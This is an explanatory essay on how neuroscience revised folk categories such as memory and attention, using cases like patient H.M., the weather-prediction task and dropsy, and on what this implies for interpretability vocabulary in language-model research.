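# Cognitive Ontology Revision in Neuroscience as a Precedent for Machine Learning Vocabulary

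## What is a cognitive ontology, and why might its categories be wrong?

Cognitive neuroscientists try to explain mental capacities, such as remembering a face or reading a word, by what happens in the brain. To do that they need a list of capacities, and the one they use came largely from everyday speech and older psychology. Philosophers and neuroscientists call such a list, together with the relations among its items, a cognitive ontology. Since the early 2000s, brain imaging has given some researchers reason to think that parts of the list are wrong.

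The left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain's left side, shows why these categories might be wrong. It is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, and in 2000 Laurent Cohen and colleagues concluded that it identifies the visual forms of words. But Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, lists other tasks that activate it, including naming pictures, naming patches of colour and reading braille. Imaging studies have found similar overlaps for deciding whether two words rhyme. On any traditional account, these tasks have little in common. Perhaps the region does one thing that psychology has no word for, or perhaps it does different things depending on which other regions are active with it. Cathy Price and Karl Friston, whose 2005 paper started much of the current debate, concluded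 that the categories needed revising.

### Three uses of one term

The term "cognitive ontology" has several senses, which Janssen, Klein and Slors distinguished in their 2017 introduction to a special issue on the subject. In the most common sense, a cognitive ontology is a claim about which mental states, processes and capacities exist and how they fit together. Every theory of the mind includes such a claim, even if its author doesn't state it. For example, someone who holds that readers have two routes from print to speech, one through stored whole words and one through sounding out, is committed to two decoding processes within reading, and evidence can count against either of them.

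Data scientists use "ontology" to mean a standard terminology. If some laboratories call a brain region V5 and others call it MT, a literature search for one name will miss findings filed under the other. The laboratories have to agree on a word, since no experiment can fix this problem. Projects such as the Cognitive Atlas, which catalogues psychology's terms, exist partly to help researchers reach such agreement.

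Philosophers also use the term for a more abstract view about what sorts of entity a theory of the mind may contain, such as states or processes, or innate modules as opposed to learned associations. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, treats belief as a state, learning as a process and language as a capacity, and notes that researchers have taken episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, to be all three. This causes practical trouble, because two groups could disagree about "episodic memory" while studying different things.

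Khalidi doubts that philosophers and computer scientists mean different things by "ontology". He thinks the difference is mostly one of emphasis, since computer scientists care how people do classify a domain and philosophers care how they ought to. Even if he is right, that difference matters a good deal for revision. A committee can settle terminology by vote, but settling whether memory is one thing or several takes evidence, and neuroscience has spent decades testing such claims.

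### From everyday words to mechanisms

Many of the disputed entries are folk categories, which are divisions of the mind taken from everyday speech, such as memory and emotion. William James's 1890 psychology textbook covered attention, perception, memory, imagination, reasoning and emotion, and researchers still use broadly the same list. Nobody derived that list from studying brains, which is a reason to check the categories but doesn't prove them wrong. People had a word for gold long before chemistry, and chemists still use it.

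Researchers cannot measure a folk category as it stands, so they define a narrower mental capacity, called a construct, which they can measure only through tasks. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) discusses in detail the example of response inhibition, which it describes as the capacity to stop an action that is already under way. The usual measure is the stop-signal task. A participant might be told to press a key whenever a face appears, but to hold back if a stop signal follows. The experimenter varies the timing of the signal, counts the failures to stop, and uses these to estimate how long the person needs to call off the action. Less time means better inhibition. Researchers have adapted the task for monkeys, rats and sheep.

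Researchers also measure response inhibition with the Simon task, in which a stimulus appears on one side of a screen and the correct response button may be on the other. People are slower when the sides conflict, presumably because they have begun to prepare the wrong response and must cancel it. But the two tasks may not measure the same capacity. Francken and colleagues point out that the Simon task might equally involve decision making or response selection, and that the case for grouping the tasks rests largely on intuition, including a feeling that both take a distinctive mental effort. Agreement between the results does little to settle the question, because it counts as confirmation only if we already assume that the tasks measure the same thing, and nobody can observe response inhibition independently of a task.

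Studying mechanisms can help show whether two tasks draw on the same capacity. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a capacity or behaviour. If two tasks engage the same mechanism, that is evidence, beyond the behaviour itself, that they draw on one capacity. Different mechanisms suggest different capacities. Francken and colleagues illustrate the second case with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching for slight, unconscious movements of the questioner's head. His answers matched those of a person who could add, but he produced them without adding. It was behavioural testing that showed what Hans was doing, so knowledge of mechanisms adds to careful work on behaviour but does not replace it.

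All this sorting aims to find kinds. A kind is a category whose members share enough causal structure that findings about some can be expected to hold for others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* contrasts this with the category of green things, which includes Venus flytraps, traffic lights and guacamole. These have little in common besides their color, so findings about guacamole don't carry over to traffic lights. Crane (2021), in *Two approaches to natural kinds*, says that the kinds of interest to philosophers of science are "projectible", meaning that they support inferences from examined cases to unexamined ones. Khalidi traces this idea to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, who thought the point of a classification was to make general statements possible.

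Khalidi uses "kind" for a grouping in the world and "category" for the concept people form of it. In his view, people can't compare the two directly, because they only have access to the world through some set of categories. But they can test a category indirectly, because one that helps them generalise, explain and predict probably corresponds to a kind.

### Splitting, lumping and the price of a bad category

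Dropsy, an old name for a swelling of the body with fluid, is a simpler example from medicine because it doesn't involve the mind. In the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, according to *History of Nephrotic Syndrome and Evolution of its Treatment* (Pal and Kaskel, 2016), physicians regarded dropsy as a disease in itself. Later in the eighteenth century, they began to distinguish cases caused by heart or liver disease. In 1827 Richard Bright, a physician at Guy's Hospital in London, connected another group of cases, in which the urine contained protein, with kidney disease. Dividing one category into several because different mechanisms underlie it is called splitting. By the time of *The Nature and Treatment of Hepatic, Cardiac and Renal Dropsy* (Leonard, 1905), identifying dropsy was only one step in a diagnosis.

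Treating dropsy as a single category caused problems, which appear in the early reports on foxglove, the plant that yields the heart drug digitalis. A physician with long experience at the Royal Infirmary in Edinburgh, whose letter appears in *An Account of the Effects of the Digitalis Purpurea in Dropsy* (1785), could not remember a single case that it had cured. Warren's reply in the same journal that year, *An Account of the Great Efficacy of the Digitalis Purpurea in Dropsies*, reported the opposite experience. William Withering had tried the plant in 163 cases. According to a review of his book, *An Account of the Fox Glove, and Some of Its Medical Uses* (1785), he concluded that it did not increase the flow of urine in every patient, but did so more often than any other medicine.

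Doctors could not tell from a diagnosis of "dropsy" which patients digitalis would help. *Digitalis in Cardiac Dropsy* (1875) describes a man whose swelling came from a leaking valve and an enlarged heart, and who recovered from it on digitalis within about eight days. One case proves little, but a doctor reading it at least knew what sort of patient to compare it with. The mixture of causes may not explain the whole quarrel of 1785, and dose probably mattered too. The Edinburgh physician saw the fluid go down but complained of the sickness that came with it, while Withering thought the drug mild in proper doses.

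Psychologists run the same risk whenever they pool results under one name. They measure "remembering" both by having people memorise word lists and by asking them to recall a childhood experience. Francken and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Kathleen McDermott and others, which found that these tasks activate partly different brain regions. If the tasks rely on different mechanisms, a treatment that improves performance on word lists may not help a patient who cannot recall her own past, and a review that averages the two kinds of study will not accurately describe either kind of remembering.

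Lumping, the opposite revision, merges several categories because one mechanism underlies them. The harm from failing to lump is harder to notice, because it consists of comparisons that nobody makes. Klein suggests a possible example. The regions that respond consistently across studies of moral decisions look much like those that respond when people imagine themselves in someone else's place. If moral reasoning is a special case of that more general ability, then two groups of researchers have been studying the same thing under different names. Joshua Greene and colleagues interpreted differences in activity between types of moral dilemma as a sign of separate pathways in the brain, but on this view they would reflect different demands on the same network. Klein calls this sort of comparison between brain regions "loose and informal", so it supports merging the categories only tentatively.

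Nature does not obviously determine how different two mechanisms must be before a category should be split. Francken and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, but their magnetism arises in different ways. Someone who wants to pick up nails can treat them as one kind of thing, but an engineer who needs to switch the magnet off cannot. No two brains match cell for cell, so every category of mechanism ignores some differences. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that these decisions depend partly on convention, and that no amount of evidence will change this. Bright's successors faced the same difficulty immediately. Bright described three varieties of diseased kidney from his post-mortems, while Robert Christison counted seven, Pierre Rayer six and Carl Rokitansky at least eight, although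 all of them had examined diseased kidneys directly.

### Language models and the tools for examining them

Machine learning uses much of the same vocabulary. Researchers write about a language model's memory, attention and hallucinations, and they too can now look inside the model.

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them with a round of arithmetic. In the transformer, the standard design, part of each round is an operation that engineers named "attention", which moves information from one token's list to another's. The numbers computed while the model processes a particular text are its activations. The weights are the numbers that govern the arithmetic, and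 they stay the same from one text to the next. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments to improve the predictions. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats.

Developers design a model's training process, but they don't write its abilities into the weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that they almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find those mechanisms, and its results so far give good reason not to infer a model's mechanism from its behaviour. For example, the paper mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built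 on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. This method does perform the addition, but researchers understood it only in retrospect.

Researchers first tried to analyse networks by studying their neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up the activations. This worked badly because a single neuron, like the fusiform gyrus, often responds to several unrelated things. Larger components are not much better, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as text in French. A direction is a pattern across many neurons, so one neuron can take part in many features.

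A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features at once. The features have no labels at first, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and names it.

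A probe starts with a property chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is true. It is a simple classifier trained to read that property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing, removing or adding internal activity and observing the effect on later processing and behaviour. If erasing a supposed "French" feature doesn't impair the model's French, either the label was wrong or the model has another way of processing French. Neuroscientists can rarely run such a clean test on a human brain.

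Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers divide a network into components and then ask what each one does, from concept-based interpretability, in which they propose a concept and look for components that correspond to it. Both approaches face the problem of vocabulary. A researcher who trains a probe for deception has assumed that deception is a category worth looking for, and one who begins with unlabelled features still has to name them, usually in ordinary English.

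Machine learning also faces a complication that neuroscience did not, because it applies words like "memory" to systems they were not made to describe. When neuroscientists tested whether "memory" names one thing in the brain, they were studying the creatures the word was made for. This raises the question of whether machine learning researchers can use neuroscience's long experience with these words, including the categories it split and the disputes it never settled, to decide what to do with them, or whether language models are different enough from brains that the field will have to work out its own categories.

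## How did "memory" become several scientific categories?

Memory is the clearest case of a folk category that neuroscientists split with broad agreement. Around 1950, researchers thought memory was spread across the brain and closely tied to perception and intellect, and they knew of no region devoted to it (Squire and Wixted, 2011). That view changed mainly because of studies of one patient, H.M.

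### A patient who learned without remembering

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime, had such severe epilepsy that by the age of 27 he could no longer work. In an experimental operation in September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus (a curved structure deep in each lobe) and some surrounding tissue. The seizures became less disabling, but from then on H.M. forgot events almost as fast as they happened.

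Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported H.M.'s case together with nine others. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember talking to a doctor just before the examination. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale where the average is also about 100. Scoville and Milner found no impairment in his perception or reasoning, so a general decline in intelligence could not explain the forgetting.

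The other cases helped to show which tissue mattered. One woman's operation had spared the hippocampal region, and she scored 125 on the same scale. Another patient had lost the hippocampus on only one side and had no lasting memory loss. Scoville and Milner concluded that the severity of the loss seemed to depend on how much of the hippocampus the surgeon had removed. They could not attribute the loss to the hippocampus alone, because the operations had always removed neighbouring tissue too. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, notes that Milner never claimed the hippocampus alone was responsible.

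H.M. retained some of what people ordinarily call memory. He could repeat six or seven digits, and by constant rehearsal he could remember a three-digit number for as long as 15 minutes, though he forgot the whole episode once his attention moved elsewhere. He also recognised people who had become famous before his operation at least as well as others his age did. He had trouble forming new lasting memories, but the tissue he had lost could not be where the old ones were stored.

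The most surprising result came from a test Milner published in 1962. She asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror, which is awkward for anyone at first. He learned to do it over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he did not remember having done the task before.

For a time, according to Squire, researchers kept memory as a single category by treating motor skills as a special case and assuming that amnesia affected all other memory. This assumption proved wrong in 1980, when Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words as well as people without amnesia, although reading is hardly a motor skill. Cohen and Squire proposed dividing memory into declarative memory, which is conscious knowledge of facts and events, and procedural memory, which is skill that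 builds up gradually and that people can say little about. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a similar distinction in 1949 between "knowing that" and "knowing how", as *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes* points out, but he had no evidence from patients to support it.

Even this division soon proved too simple. Someone who has recently read the word "garden" is more likely to complete "gar" as "garden", whether or not they remember reading it. Psychologists call this effect priming. Amnesic patients show it too, and Hamann (1995) concluded that it does not depend on the brain structures damaged in amnesia. But priming can follow a single exposure, so it is not much like a skill. Researchers gradually narrowed "procedural" to skills and habits, and adopted "nondeclarative" for every kind of learning that amnesia spares.

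### A double dissociation

So far, the evidence showed only that amnesic patients failed at recall but succeeded at other tasks. This single dissociation could also occur if there were only one memory system, which could still manage easy tasks but not hard ones when damaged. To rule that out, researchers looked for patients with the reverse pattern, who would remember the session that amnesic patients forgot but fail the task that amnesic patients could learn.

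Barbara Knowlton and her colleagues used a task in which people pretend to forecast the weather. *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease* (Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues, 1996) describes its design in full. On each trial a computer shows one to three cards from a set of four, each with a different shape on it. The participant chooses rain or sunshine and then learns which was correct. Across all the combinations, one card goes with sunshine 75% of the time, another 56%, another 44% and the last 25%. None of the 14 possible combinations guarantees either outcome. Even when the card most associated with sunshine appears alone, rain follows 15% of the time. Memorising a particular trial therefore helps little, and people have to learn the odds over many trials. The experimenters count an answer as correct if it is the likelier outcome for that combination, whatever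 the feedback on that trial, so someone who guesses scores about 50%.

Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, had already found that amnesic patients improved at a probabilistic classification task at the same rate as healthy people, from 50% to about 65% correct. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, then compared amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease but not dementia. Parkinson's disrupts the neostriatum (the caudate nucleus and putamen, deep in the brain). The amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered very little about the session, whereas the Parkinson's patients remembered the session but did not improve at the task over 50 trials. This pattern would not have appeared if one group had simply been worse at everything difficult.

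Parkinson's can also affect the frontal lobes, but patients with frontal lobe damage performed satisfactorily on the same task. This suggests that frontal lobe effects did not cause the Parkinson's patients' poor performance.

Thirteen patients with Huntington's disease, which destroys cells in the caudate and putamen, did not measurably improve over 150 trials, while twelve healthy people reached about 70% accuracy. This result would have been much weaker evidence on its own, because the patients also did worse than the healthy group on a multiple-choice test about the session, and a general decline could have explained both failures.

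The same patients learned normally in a second task, in which people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. Earlier studies had also found normal priming in Huntington's disease. Letter-string learning and priming are both nondeclarative and both survive in amnesia, yet they evidently do not depend on the brain structures needed for the weather task. Nondeclarative memory is thus itself divided into abilities that share little except that they are not declarative, and a finding about habits should not be expected to hold for priming.

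### How far the weather task can be trusted

The double dissociation is good evidence that people have more than one way to learn, but weaker evidence about which one healthy people use. Healthy people begin to outperform amnesic patients after about 50 trials, and *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* suggests that this is because declarative memory eventually contributes. Shohamy (2009) likewise describes amnesic patients' performance as intact early in the task and impaired later.

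Amanda Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, raises a more serious doubt about the weather task. She tested young people, healthy older people and people with Parkinson's. The healthy older group also did poorly on the task, and her results suggested that success depended on explicit processes such as testing hypotheses. Only the Parkinson's patients had trouble with a second task, which required people to combine several dimensions of a stimulus in a way that is hard to put into words. If she is right, the weather task was a poorer measure of unconscious habit learning than Knowlton's group supposed, though her second task points to much the same division.

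Inferences from damaged brains to healthy ones also need an extra assumption. *Asking the right questions*, a critique of how researchers study these two systems, observes that if amnesic patients can do a task, it is possible without declarative memory, but that healthy people, who have both systems available, may do it differently. The two systems may also interact. Ryman and Poston, writing about disorders of the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the neostriatum), find the declarative and nondeclarative headings useful but do not treat the systems as independent.

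### Why the monkeys seemed to disagree

Animal experiments eventually supported the new account, but at first they seemed to contradict it. Soon after H.M.'s case became known, Scoville went to Montreal and performed the same operation on monkeys. These monkeys, and others with similar damage, learned tasks that H.M. could not. Squire writes that this made some researchers reluctant for years to accept the findings from H.M.

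Researchers had mistakenly assumed that a task measures the same capacity in monkeys and humans. In one standard test, the subject sees two objects and must learn which one hides a reward. People usually memorise the answer within a trial or two, whereas monkeys learn it as a habit over hundreds of trials. *Visual habit formation in monkeys with neurotoxic lesions of the ventrocaudal neostriatum*, by Fernandez-Ruiz, Wang and colleagues, cites earlier work with a day between trials, in which removing the medial temporal lobe did not impair this learning but removing a visual area of the temporal lobe did. In 1978 Mortimer Mishkin reported results that better matched human forgetting. He showed monkeys an object once and, after a delay, rewarded them for choosing a new object over the familiar one. Monkeys with medial temporal damage did badly.

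With that test, researchers could study the effect of removing one structure at a time in animals, which would be unethical in people. Over the following decade, they found that the cortex next to the hippocampus also matters for memory. This helps explain why H.M., who had lost both, had a more severe memory impairment than patients with damage to the hippocampus alone.

The comparison also led to the prediction that if people fail the object task only because they try to memorise it, patients who cannot memorise should eventually learn it as monkeys do. *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005) reports tests of two patients with large medial temporal lesions over many weeks. Both gradually learned which object to choose in each pair, although they could not describe the task at the start of a session. Their knowledge was also rigid, and their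 performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the format. Two patients are a very small sample, but the result matches the prediction and would be odd if memory were a single faculty.

### What each division rests on

*Unconscious knowledge* notes that researchers proposed many more distinctions than they kept. The main ones they kept are not all based on the same kind of evidence.

| Division | What it separates | What it mainly rests on |
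|---|---|---|
| Working and long-term memory | Holding and using information now; retaining it after attention has moved on | Behaviour and lesions |
| Declarative and nondeclarative | Conscious knowledge of facts and events; learning that appears only in performance | Lesions, anatomy and reports of awareness |
| Skills and habits, priming, conditioning | Different forms of nondeclarative learning | Lesions and anatomy |
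| Episodic and semantic | Remembering events one lived through; knowing facts | Subjective experience, with disputed support from lesions |

A double dissociation also supports the division between short-term and long-term memory. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., a man who could repeat only about two spoken digits but whose long-term learning was normal, roughly the opposite of H.M.'s pattern. No fixed length of time separates the two kinds of memory. H.M. could keep a number in mind for a quarter of an hour by rehearsing it, but he lost faces and designs, which are hard to rehearse, in less than a minute.

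The distinction between episodic and semantic memory is less secure. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced it in 1972 and later made the sense of reliving an event central to it. A person can know that Paris is in France without remembering having learned it. Some patients seem to lose one kind of memory and keep the other. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory* describes H.C., a 22-year-old woman whose hippocampus was about 30% smaller than normal on both sides. She did badly on tests of memory for personal and public events but had normal knowledge of facts, including facts about herself. However, her condition dated from before birth, so her brain could have developed other ways of learning facts as she grew up. The paper also lists studies of other patients that count against the dissociation, and H.M. had trouble learning new facts as well as new events.

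Any division that relies on subjective experience is also hard to carry over to animals, because a researcher can't ask a mouse whether it remembers the training, as she could a patient. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory function*, a review of methods for testing mice, uses the declarative and nondeclarative scheme but leaves open how well a classification based on humans and other primates suits mice. It also notes that the categories overlap.

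Researchers kept "memory" as a loose heading and added adjectives to name its kinds. According to Squire, declarative memory is what people mean by "memory" in everyday speech, so the old word was a fairly good name for that branch of the new scheme. It misled researchers only when they expected findings about that branch to hold for the others. Keeping the word made the revision easy to adopt, because nobody had to relabel old results or teach doctors a new vocabulary, and a researcher who doubted one of the new divisions could go on using the rest.

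### Where the taxonomy is still in doubt

Some current disputes are about where memory ends and other mental abilities begin. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues asked five amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach. As a group, the patients did markedly worse than healthy people, and they tended to describe scattered details that did not form a coherent place. People don't ordinarily call imagining a beach memory. But if the hippocampus assembles both remembered and invented scenes, it serves both memory and imagination, and a better ontology might group part of one with part of the other.

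Squire and several colleagues replied in 2010 that their own patients with hippocampal damage could describe imagined future events normally. They suggested that the patients in the earlier study might have had more extensive damage. People also build imagined scenes partly from memories, so a patient who has lost old memories might struggle to imagine for that reason alone. Because the two groups disagree about the basic finding, it is too early to redefine the category based on it.

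In 2010, Katharina Henke challenged the use of consciousness as the main dividing line between memory systems and proposed distinguishing them by how they process information. Her model has one system that quickly forms flexible associations, another that slowly forms rigid ones, and a third that quickly registers single items. The hippocampus supports the first, whether or not the person is aware of learning. This model would change the existing taxonomy considerably. For instance, semantic memory would be grouped with habits as a slow and rigid form of learning, although people are conscious of the facts they know.

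Her case depends on showing that the hippocampus takes part in unconscious learning. In 1999 Marvin Chun and Elizabeth Phelps had people search for a target among distracting shapes. Healthy people got faster when arrangements were repeated, even though they didn't notice the repetition, but amnesic patients showed no such benefit. This looks like an unconscious memory that amnesia destroys, which the standard taxonomy does not allow for. Joseph Manns and Squire then found that patients whose damage was confined to the hippocampus did benefit from the repetition, while patients with larger lesions did not. That weakens the evidence that the hippocampus itself is involved, but the results from patients with larger lesions are still hard to reconcile with the view that the medial temporal lobe serves only conscious memory. Squire (2020), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, still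 treats conscious awareness as the key to the division.

In *Working memory is not a natural kind and cannot explain central cognition* (2021), the philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin raises a more basic objection to working memory, arguing that it is not a kind at all. Psychologists define working memory by two functions, holding information in mind and manipulating it. Gomez-Lavin argues that nothing in the brain performs these functions in a single, coherent way, so explaining reasoning by "working memory" only redescribes the reasoning. He also thinks the label hides real differences among the ways brains retain and transform information.

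Defenders of working memory as a category can point out that it supports predictions. People who do well on one demanding working memory task tend to do well on others, and also on tests of reasoning. This is some of what we would expect if the tasks share causal structure, but it does not show that a single capacity produces the scores. Several separate abilities shared by the tests could produce the same correlation. Defenders can also reject the demand for a single mechanism. Khalidi holds that a psychological construct can be valid without coinciding with any neural structure or process, though philosophers disagree about this for psychological constructs in general.

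Lesions have helped researchers less with working memory than with long-term memory. Researchers could split long-term memory because some patients had lost a large part of it and little else, and could be tested on many different tasks. Working memory has no patient like H.M. The closest is K.F., who had trouble mostly with items he heard and did considerably better when he saw the same items written down. His case is a reason to separate memory for sounds from memory for sights, but researchers cannot tell from it whether a single system coordinates the two.

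## Why are "attention" and "emotion" still disputed as scientific categories?

Neuroscientists have largely settled on a taxonomy for memory, but not for attention or emotion, though they have studied all three for decades. Some want to stop using "attention" as the name of anything in the brain. They disagree even about what an emotion word like "fear" refers to.

### The many meanings of "attention"

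William James wrote in 1890 that "everyone knows what attention is". He went on, in a passage quoted in *Shifting Instead of Drifting*, to describe the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought, and withdrawing from some things to deal with others. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) reply in *No one knows what attention is* that the popularity of James's remark has held research back. They note that his contemporary F. H. Bradley had already complained that people used the word for many phenomena without much concern for the processes behind them.

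Since then the list of phenomena has grown. Hommel and colleagues found that textbooks and websites credit attention with the ability to concentrate on one event, search a scene, do several tasks at once, control eye movements, and stay ready for something that might happen. Some entries are nearly opposites. "Selective attention" is the ability to ignore misleading information, while "involuntary attention" is the processing of irrelevant information. A single mechanism is unlikely to do all of this.

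In the best-known division of the category of attention, Michael Posner and his colleagues distinguish alerting (becoming and staying ready), orienting (selecting a place or a sense to take information from) and executive control (resolving conflicts between possible responses). In 2002 Jin Fan, Posner and others published a short test of all three. The participant presses a key to show which way an arrow points, while arrows beside it point the same or the opposite way. Sometimes a cue warns that the arrow is about to appear, and sometimes the cue also shows where. The time a warning saves measures alerting, the further time saved by knowing the place measures orienting, and the delay from conflicting arrows measures executive control. Hommel and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the functions people call attention can be separated.

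This resembles the way researchers divided memory, but nobody has shown that Posner's three headings are the right place to stop dividing attention. Researchers have long divided orienting, for example, into attention that a person directs and attention that a striking stimulus captures. Some findings fit neither description. People prioritize things that have earned them rewards in the past, even when those things are neither striking nor relevant to their current task. Edward Awh and two colleagues therefore proposed a third factor, selection history. Hommel and colleagues regard this as an ad hoc fix, because what someone has selected in the past overlaps with what has rewarded them. Reward can be divided further too, since its size and its probability affect choices differently.

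Other classifications cut across all of these. The main table in *Attention: a descriptive taxonomy* sorts kinds of attention by seven questions, such as whether the object of attention is inside or outside the mind, whether a person chose to attend, and whether they attend to a place, an object or a feature like colour. Such a scheme helps researchers specify which kind they mean, but it doesn't show whether any two kinds depend on different mechanisms.

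### Impaired attention with a normal visual cortex

When an animal attends to something it sees, neurons in its visual cortex respond more strongly to that thing. This is the best understood sign of attention in the brain, and it suggests that attention works by strengthening some signals at the expense of others. Experiments on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct eye and head movements, have made that account harder to accept. Each side of the colliculus maps the opposite half of the visual field.

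Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon (2013) review the experiments, several of them their own, in *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention*. In 2010 Lovejoy and Krauzlis trained monkeys to watch a display containing two patches of moving dots. A coloured cue marked the location of the relevant patch. The dots in that patch then moved briefly in one of four directions, and the monkey reported the direction with an eye movement or, in another version, a button press. The researchers temporarily silenced part of the superior colliculus with a chemical. When the cued patch lay in the affected part of the visual field, the monkeys did very badly. They tended to report the direction of the other patch, which they should have ignored, rather than guessing.

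The monkeys could still see motion in the affected region, because their performance dropped only slightly when the researchers showed a single patch there with nothing competing. The button-press version makes a problem with eye movement unlikely. The monkeys seem to have lost much of their ability to base a decision on the correct patch.

Zénon and Krauzlis (2012), in *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, then tested whether the colliculus has this effect by way of the visual cortex. Their monkeys had to press a button if the cued patch changed direction. The researchers again silenced part of the colliculus, this time while recording from neurons in two cortical areas that process visual motion and that attention is known to affect. The monkeys became much worse at detecting changes in the affected region but responded normally to patches elsewhere. If the colliculus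 worked by strengthening signals in these cortical areas, silencing it should have weakened or eliminated the strengthening, but the strengthening did not change. The neurons also registered the change in motion just as well as before, although the monkeys often failed to report it.

So an animal can show the usual sign of attention in visual cortex without attending in the way that matters for its behaviour. This is only a single dissociation, like the early findings in amnesia. The researchers also did not record everywhere, so the decisive change could have been in another cortical area, such as the frontal eye fields, although Krauzlis and colleagues think that feedback from there would have altered the visual neurons too. A later experiment on two monkeys suggests a route below the cortex. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* reports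 that neurons in the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, do lose some of their attention-related activity when the colliculus is silenced.

Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, found that silencing either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus could impair attention. They used the accompanying change in eye movements to judge how strongly they had disrupted each structure. By that measure, the colliculus needed about half as much disruption as the frontal eye fields to produce a deficit.

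A researcher can describe these results in two ways. In the first, attention has at least two parts, strengthening sensory signals and selecting which signals will guide a decision, and the colliculus is needed for the second part. In the other, only the selection counts as attention, and the changes in visual cortex tend to accompany it. *The active construction of the visual world* separates two similar senses of the word, the planning or making of eye movements towards important places and the strengthening of sensory signals. The recordings are consistent with both descriptions, because the choice between them depends on what "attention" means.

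### Whether to keep the word

One reason for giving up "attention" is that it encourages circular explanations. Suppose someone notices a red car more quickly than a grey one, and a psychologist explains this by saying that the red car attracted the person's attention. If the only evidence of attention is that the person noticed the car more quickly, the explanation just renames the finding. Hommel and colleagues credit Britt Anderson (2011), among others, with pointing out that people tend to treat attention as the cause of the same effects they use to identify it.

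One dispute about attention concerns object substitution masking, in which people fail to see a briefly shown target if some surrounding dots stay on the screen after it disappears. Endel Põder proposed that attention reaches the target's location too late, when only a degraded trace remains. *Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking* objects that this explanation relies on a process nobody has described. It notes that researchers have called attention a limited resource, a filter, a spotlight, a zoom lens and a glue, and that none of these metaphors identifies a mechanism.

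Hommel and colleagues add that some researchers use "attention" to mean the bottleneck that stops people from processing everything at once, while others use it to mean the way people cope with that bottleneck. They also argue that the boundary between attention and neighbouring concepts is artificial. For more than forty years, neuroscientists have debated whether the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, directs attention or represents the intention to act. Some evidence suggests that the question is badly posed. People preparing to grasp something become better at detecting an object of unusual size, and people preparing to point become better at detecting one in an unusual place. Preparing an action evidently changes what a person notices, so an experiment may be unable to separate attention from intention.

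They propose starting instead with mechanisms that researchers understand and seeing what these can explain. Their example is the evolution of the colliculus. An early vertebrate threatened from two directions could escape by averaging its two responses. But an animal that averaged its responses to two pieces of food would swim between them and miss both, so the circuit for approach needs one response to suppress the other. This suppression is a kind of selection and resembles James's "withdrawal from some things", but it comes from the demands of movement and requires no separate attention system.

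The philosopher Wayne Wu defends attention as a scientific category by defining it more narrowly, as selection for action. An agent perceives many things at once and could respond to them in many ways. To act, it has to let one of those things guide one of those responses, and Wu calls that selection attention. He argues that experimenters already assume something like this. When a participant correctly reports the motion of a cued patch while ignoring another, experimenters conclude that she attended to the cued one.

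By Wu's definition, Lovejoy and Krauzlis's monkeys were attending to the wrong patch when they reported its motion, whatever a recording from visual cortex showed. The colliculus experiments would then help explain how the brain produces attention, without casting doubt on whether attention exists. The definition also avoids circularity, as long as nobody cites attention as the cause of the selection. But being alert is not a form of selection, so Posner's first category would need another name or a separate argument for including it.

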